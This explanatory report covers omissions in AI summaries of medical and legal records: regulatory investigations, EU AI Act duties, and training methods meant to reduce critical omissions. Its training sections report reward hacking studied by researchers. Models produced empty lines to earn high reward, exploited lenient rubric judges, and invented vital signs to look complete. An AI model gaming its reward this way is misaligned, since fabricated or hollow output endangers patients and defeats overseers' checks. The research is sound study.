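In August 2026, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, into how AI scribes have harmed or could harm patients and who is accountable for the tools' safety. It expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB has already found that NHS work on scribes focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients, and that routes for reporting AI incidents may not be reliable enough.

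The few available figures support that concern. The MHRA received only five reports about AI voice tools in the twelve months to the start of May, according to a *Health Service Journal* article relayed by Patient Safety Learning. The MHRA said the reports concerned incorrect information, problems saving files, and patient consent. Experts told the journal that they would have expected more reports and that many providers didn't know about the reporting system or were too busy to use it.

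The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals for former members of the military. In January 2026, its inspector general warned that AI chat tools can produce inaccurate output, "including omissions", that may affect diagnosis and treatment. The inspector general's memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no formal system for identifying, tracking or resolving the risks.

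The inspectors published their full findings in June as *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Staff could use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patient information. The inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and classified 79 as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing.

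The VA required its AI scribe to be tested before deployment and monitored afterward, but did not require this for the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text from its sources. The difference also matters for omissions, because a doctor who reads a chat tool's summary may never open the notes behind it.

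The inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. That is weak evidence of safety, because staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient. If a chat tool's summary left out a blood thinner, staff might report only the bleeding. The VA had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI, so it couldn't look back for a pattern.

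The VA agreed to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to include AI in its safety reporting, with a target date of April 2027. These changes could make harmful omissions easier to trace, but only if staff notice that something is missing.

### Asylum and court summaries under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some legal uses that medical device law doesn't cover. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps public authorities examine asylum applications and AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. Vendors of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare how they measured it. The Act doesn't set a minimum recall for summaries, so a vendor could report a measure that doesn't count omissions unless technical standards require a better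 one.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Some summary tools may be exempt from the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, even if they are on the high-risk list. The exemption covers a system that performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the decision. The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching, text processing and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

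If an interview summary leaves out the police detention of a claimant's brother, and the official deciding the claim relies on the summary, the omission could determine the outcome. It would then be hard to describe the tool as having no material influence. A vendor could still argue that summarizing is preparatory because an official decides the claim, and this argument would be stronger if the official always read the full transcript.

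The vendor makes this assessment first and must document it, although authorities can challenge it later. A vendor that tests its summaries only for false statements could easily underestimate how much they influence decisions.

The Act doesn't cover the British Home Office's use of its own tool on claims in the UK. Its high-risk category for justice is also limited to tools for courts and similar bodies, so it wouldn't normally include software a law firm uses to summarize a client's contract.

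## Training models against consequential omission

Developers could train models to leave out fewer important facts, instead of leaving reviewers and regulators to deal with omissions afterwards. Training usually rewards summaries that resemble human ones, please raters or avoid unsupported claims, which makes the model more likely to produce similar summaries. A summary can do all three and still leave out a patient's anaphylaxis after penicillin.

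### Imitating human summaries

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each word of a summary that a person wrote. If a clinician left out a patient's penicillin reaction, training makes the model less likely to mention it. The model learns to reproduce the gaps in human summaries, and Fox and colleagues found material errors or gaps in every clinician's note they audited. Even a complete summary gives little protection against omissions, because the standard method counts every word about equally and "penicillin" is one word among hundreds.

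In *SPEER*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral and Zephyr, on about 167,000 admissions to a New York hospital. Only 5.7% of the medical concepts in the source notes also appeared in the clinicians' summaries, so the models had to learn to be very selective. Across three test sets, Mistral's summaries included an average of 34% of the concepts that the clinicians had taken from the notes, and Zephyr's included 39%. Newer models would probably do better, but more training to imitate clinicians' summaries can't teach a model to include what clinicians habitually leave out.

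### Preferring one summary to another

Preference training uses pairs of summaries in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

y⁺ is the preferred summary and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability of a summary under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred summary becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

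This formula doesn't check either summary against the source record. If a rater doesn't notice a missing allergy and picks the smoother summary, training makes that omission more likely. This is an inference from how the method works, but physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in the test by Biro and colleagues, which suggests that raters would often miss such omissions.

A small legal experiment shows that the choice of measure can change which model looks best. Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025), in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, trained models to summarize rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court. An attorney then ranked summaries of 25 rulings by five versions, placing the version with the highest ROUGE score, trained with DPO, last and the version with the lowest score first. The top-ranked version was trained using a separate reward model,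 which scores summaries by predicting people's preferences. In early attempts at this kind of training, the model earned high rewards by producing empty lines and random characters. The attorney graded legal quality and use of Icelandic, so the results don't show whether preference training reduced omissions.

### Pairs that differ by one fact

Developers can avoid depending on raters to notice omissions by taking a good text, damaging one detail and marking the damaged copy as worse. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers about safety regulations, using 10,000 training pairs. In a fifth of the pairs, the rejected answer got a condition wrong. Some of these answers dropped the condition, so that a rule for pressures above 50 megapascals appeared to apply at any pressure.

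| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Share of conditions wrong or missing |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17% |
| DPO with ordinary pairs | 13% |
| DPO with pairs that differ by one detail | 10% |

The improvement probably occurs because the two texts differ only in the detail, so training acts mainly on the words that carry it. Performance also improved on medical guidelines, where the rate of all detail errors fell from 24% to 14% without any training on medical data.

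This is good evidence that training can teach a model to keep qualifiers. It is weaker evidence that training can teach a model to keep whole facts, because the task asked the model to extract each requirement with its conditions. A summarizer also has to decide whether to mention the requirement at all.

Earlier medical work focused on false statements. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) used ChatGPT to turn good summaries into plausible but hallucinated ones, which served as the rejected examples. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) found that pairs edited by GPT-4 worked better than pairs edited by GPT-3.5 on word overlap and two measures of factuality. Neither paper measured how often the trained models omitted a critical fact.

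No published experiment seems to have trained a summarizer on pairs that differ only in one missing critical fact and then counted its critical omissions. Fox and colleagues built 298 omission pairs of roughly this form, but they were meant for testing judges, and 298 is few compared with 10,000.

Such pairs might also teach the model to write more, if the better summary is always the longer one. A safer design, also untested, might replace the critical fact with a trivial one of the same length, such as replacing the penicillin reaction with an old ankle sprain. The model could then reduce its loss only by learning which fact matters more.

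### Penalizing only unsupported claims

If a reward does nothing except subtract points for unsupported claims, an empty summary gets a perfect score. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, tried to prevent this in a method called VERI-DPO. A model wrote eight summaries of each set of hospital notes, and another model checked every claim against the patient's record. Each summary then received this score:

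score = S − 3N − 0.5A + 0.25 × min(S + N + A, 12) − penalties for repetition and filler

S is the number of claims in the summary that the record supports, N the number it contradicts and A the number it neither supports nor contradicts. The fourth term rewards a summary for including more claims, up to 12. The team kept a pair of summaries for training only if their scores differed by at least two points and their claim counts by no more than six. Other filters limited the errors in the preferred summary.

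On 120 sets of notes from 20 new patients, the share of claims that GPT-4o judged contradicted fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. Supported claims rose from 12.0 to 14.6 per summary, so the improvement did not come from including less information. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the share of contradicted claims fell much less, from 11.2% to 10.2%.

The team also trained models without the controls on coverage and repetition. In those training pairs, the preferred summary averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected one. The resulting models made 12.4 supported claims per summary, slightly more than the untrained model's 12.0 but fewer than the 13.1 made by matched models trained with the controls. They also repeated themselves about five times as much as the matched models. In this experiment, rewarding accuracy alone led to repetition more than to shorter summaries.

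VERI-DPO measures coverage by counting claims, regardless of their importance. Each supported claim adds 1.25 points to the score, or 1 point after the twelfth, whether it concerns a flu vaccination or anaphylaxis.

### A reward weighted by severity

A reward aimed at consequential omissions needs to give each missing fact its own weight. A simple version is:

R = −Σwᵢ − λu − cL

The sum covers every required fact *i* that the summary omits, and wᵢ is that fact's severity weight. The number of unsupported claims is u, and λ is the penalty for each. L is the summary's length in hundreds of words, and c is the penalty per hundred words. Even a summary with no omissions or unsupported claims would score below zero, because the length penalty accounts for the time it takes to read.

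Summaries A and B, for the patient with 20 required facts, illustrate this. A omits four minor facts, and B omits only the anaphylaxis after penicillin. Suppose each is 200 words long and makes no unsupported claims. A third summary, C, contains all 20 facts but is 600 words long and makes one unsupported claim. The penalty for that claim, λ, is 1 throughout the table.

| Weights | A | B | C | Best |
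|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every missing fact 1; length 0.5 per 100 words | −4 − 0 − 1 = −5 | −1 − 0 − 1 = **−2** | 0 − 1 − 3 = −4 | B |
| Anaphylaxis 10, minor facts 0.5; length 0.5 | −2 − 0 − 1 = **−3** | −10 − 0 − 1 = −11 | 0 − 1 − 3 = −4 | A |
| Anaphylaxis 10, minor facts 0.5; length 0.1 | −2 − 0 − 0.2 = −2.2 | −10 − 0 − 0.2 = −10.2 | 0 − 1 − 0.6 = **−1.6** | C |

Each of the three summaries scores highest under one set of weights. With equal weights, training would favor B, the summary that could kill the patient. Severity weights move B to last place, and the length penalty then decides between A and C. If C's false claim were that the patient takes warfarin, a penalty of 1 for unsupported claims would be far too low. Raising it to 5 in the last row would give C a score of −5.6 and make A the best again. A good reward would therefore penalize false claims according to their severity too.

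### Including everything to be safe

The same formula shows when a fact is worth including. With a length penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words, a ten-word sentence lowers the score by 0.05. A minor fact with a weight of 0.5 adds ten times that, so training would push the model to include every minor fact on the list. With a penalty of 6 points per 100 words, the sentence would lower the score by 0.6. Minor facts would then not be worth including, but the anaphylaxis, with a weight of 10, still would be.

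A model also has to estimate each fact's importance. If a detail has a 1% chance of being critical, the expected penalty for omitting it is 0.1 points, which is more than the 0.05-point penalty for including it. A model trained with small penalties for length and large ones for omission would therefore include almost everything. The reader would then face a document nearly as long as the record and might miss the anaphylaxis anyway.

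The reward encourages the model to drop facts that are not on the checklist, because they take up space but have zero weight. This is a serious weakness of fixed checklists, since most of the expert-written lawsuit summaries that Dou and colleagues studied included information that was not on the checklist.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

Training needs thousands of scores, so software usually has to identify the missing facts. A judge that can't detect omissions provides almost no training signal. One of the yes-or-no judges that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 40% of notes with an omission and 32% of clean ones. If each flag deducted 10 points, notes with an omission would lose 4.0 points on average and clean ones 3.2, a difference of 0.8. Their fact-by-fact pipeline, which flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean ones, would increase the difference to about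 2.2 points.

Checklists make the judge's task more specific, but models can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. Its reward depended on how many checklist items a judge model marked as met. At regular intervals, three stronger models reviewed the items that had newly earned credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of new medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

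Many of these mistakes would hide omissions. In about 17% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the answer made the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. In another 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for absent content "vacuous credit". When grading a summary, a judge like this might accept "epilepsy" for "suspected epilepsy", and training would then reward the model for dropping the qualifier.

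Even with a better judge, the trained model's answers were more complete than the original model's but less accurate, concise and relevant. Strong models grading with the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but those grading without it preferred the original model's. The models were answering questions, not summarizing records, but a checklist that mostly rewards the presence of facts could have the same effect on a summarizer.

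Rewarding completeness can lead a model to invent facts. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write clinical notes that a judge would rate as complete. The judge's instructions rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so the judge overrated notes with invented readings. The team first tried to correct this by having a stronger model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight graded notes.

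The correction failed when the eight notes were typical outputs of the untrained model. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after training. At the initial rate, eight typical notes have only about a 12% chance of including one such case, so the stronger model would seldom have seen the problem. The team then picked the eight notes from a model optimized for the judge's score, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. After training with the resulting correction, the share was 1.0%. Both versions improved the completeness score. Another AI model, rather than physicians, graded the notes.

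The same approach might help with omissions. Developers could train a model briefly, look for the important facts it has learned to drop, and correct the judge before training further. They would also have to watch for invented answers to required items. A model rewarded for stating a patient's allergies could learn to write "no known allergies" whenever the transcript doesn't mention any.

In law, *LexReward* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from detailed rewards. A reward model based on legal rubrics raised the average score for required legal elements by 6.04 points compared with supervised fine-tuning. A simpler reward for word overlap improved the final answers but left that average almost unchanged, and the scores for components such as the legal basis stayed flat or fell. The study tested legal text generation in general, so it doesn't show how often a summary would omit an exception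 or a settlement term.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

Clinicians correct AI drafts every day, and each correction could serve as a training example. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined edits to 30,000 notes from a commercial scribe sold by Abridge, where most of the team had worked. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information unavailable to the model, such as a test result nobody had mentioned aloud. A model trained on such edits may start inventing test results.

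Real edits are private, so the team simulated some using public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries for 5,821 admissions, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what the patient's clinician had written. Between 23% and 32% of its changes restored omitted information.

Training on all the edits improved coverage but reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B's score for matching the clinician's medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38 out of 1, while its accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the team trained only on edits that the source notes supported, coverage still generally improved, with little or no loss of accuracy. Qwen's summaries also grew from 109 words to 220. The added length may not be padding, because the clinicians' summaries were generally much longer than the drafts.

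Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten admissions. They judged the model trained on all the edits less faithful to the notes than the untrained model in eight cases. The model trained on the filtered edits was at least as faithful in nine.

The simulation probably overstates how much models can learn about omissions from real edits. GPT-5.5 had the clinician's finished summary and could restore whatever the draft lacked, whereas a busy clinician restores only what he or she notices. The residents at NYU Langone deleted about twice as much from AI drafts as they added. If clinicians sign drafts without noticing a missing drug, training on those drafts would treat the omission as correct.

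### Who sets the weights

Clinicians are the obvious choice to grade medical facts. *G-CARL* (2026), which trains models to explain medical reports to patients, comes close to using a severity-weighted reward. Clinicians revise a checklist for each case, and each item is weighted by its clinical significance. This work is slow, and graders need clear criteria, such as the written rubric that Fox and colleagues used.

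Harm grades can rank anaphylaxis above an ankle sprain, but the reward formula also requires a number for how many ankle sprains equal one anaphylaxis. Under Schumacher and colleagues' weights, minor omissions can together outweigh a critical one. Developers can prevent this by making the critical weight larger than all the minor weights combined. If a patient's other 19 facts were all minor, their weights would total 9.5 at 0.5 each, so a critical weight of 10 would be just enough.

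Damages awarded under liability law would make poor weights for omissions. They include lost wages, so a missing drug would count for more in a banker's chart than in a pensioner's. An asylum claimant who wins a court challenge usually gets a new decision rather than money, so an omission that could send someone back to persecution might have a weight of zero. There are also no publicly known malpractice cases about AI scribes from which to estimate average damages.

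The law's standard of care is more useful because developers can use it to identify facts that a competent professional would always check, such as blood thinners before surgery or exceptions to a liability cap. Developers could give those facts the highest weights, even though no court has said exactly how high the weights should be.

Weights also depend on the reader, as with the confidentiality exception in the invented software contract. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) describes a model that can be told to favor completeness, conciseness or a balance of the two. A hospital could ask such a model for longer summaries before surgery. That would change how much the model includes, but not necessarily which facts it puts first.

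If a vendor alone sets the weights, it may favor brief notes because they please the doctors who try the product. Hospitals could ask to see the weights, or at least the list of facts the vendor treats as critical.

### Changes outside the summarizer

A system can also separate the choice of facts from the writing. In SPEER, Adams and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which medical concepts a clinician would include. The system marked those concepts in the source notes. A language model fine-tuned for this format then listed the concepts to use in each sentence before writing it. Coverage rose from 34% to 43% for Mistral and from 39% to 44% for Zephyr. The share of medical terms with no match in the notes fell from 12.6% to 7.8% for Mistral and from 13.8% to 8.4% for Zephyr.

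When the team added the list of concepts to the prompt without the planning step, coverage improved, but Mistral's share of unsupported terms rose to 15.1%. Adams and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the list and took less account of how each term was used in the notes.

Like OmitEHR, SPEER's classifier can inherit the gaps in clinicians' summaries. It also uses how often the notes mention a concept, because frequently mentioned concepts tend to be important. This would make it less likely to select a penicillin reaction that appears once.

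Deciding what to keep before writing can help even without training. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that had stored a user's preference for short answers. Their answers lacked decision-critical information in 23–68% of cases, depending on the model. A one-line instruction lowered this to 13–58%, and a two-stage process that first identified what had to stay lowered it to 10–44%. The instruction mainly made the models disclose that something was missing, which helps because the reader can then look for it. Undisclosed omissions fell from 18–54% to 2–8%.

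Other systems extract or check facts separately. Reading court files chunk by chunk recovered much of what the summaries had missed, but also brought in more irrelevant material. Dou and colleagues also built an agent that searches the files for each checklist item. It used at least 36% less text than reading everything and performed competitively. Adapting it to another field requires a new checklist but no retraining. But extraction doesn't guarantee a better summary, as Asgari and colleagues found with consultation notes.

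A detector such as the one by Lin and colleagues works with any summarizer and can show the clinician what was left out. A hospital can inspect the detector's flags and adjust how many are shown, which is harder to do with priorities that training has built into a model. But someone has to read the flags for every summary, whereas a better-trained model would produce fewer omissions to flag.

The two approaches could also work together. When a clinician confirms a flagged omission and adds the fact, the draft and the corrected version form a training pair. Unlike ordinary edits, these pairs would include omissions the clinician might never have noticed alone. Nobody seems to have trained a summarizer this way yet.
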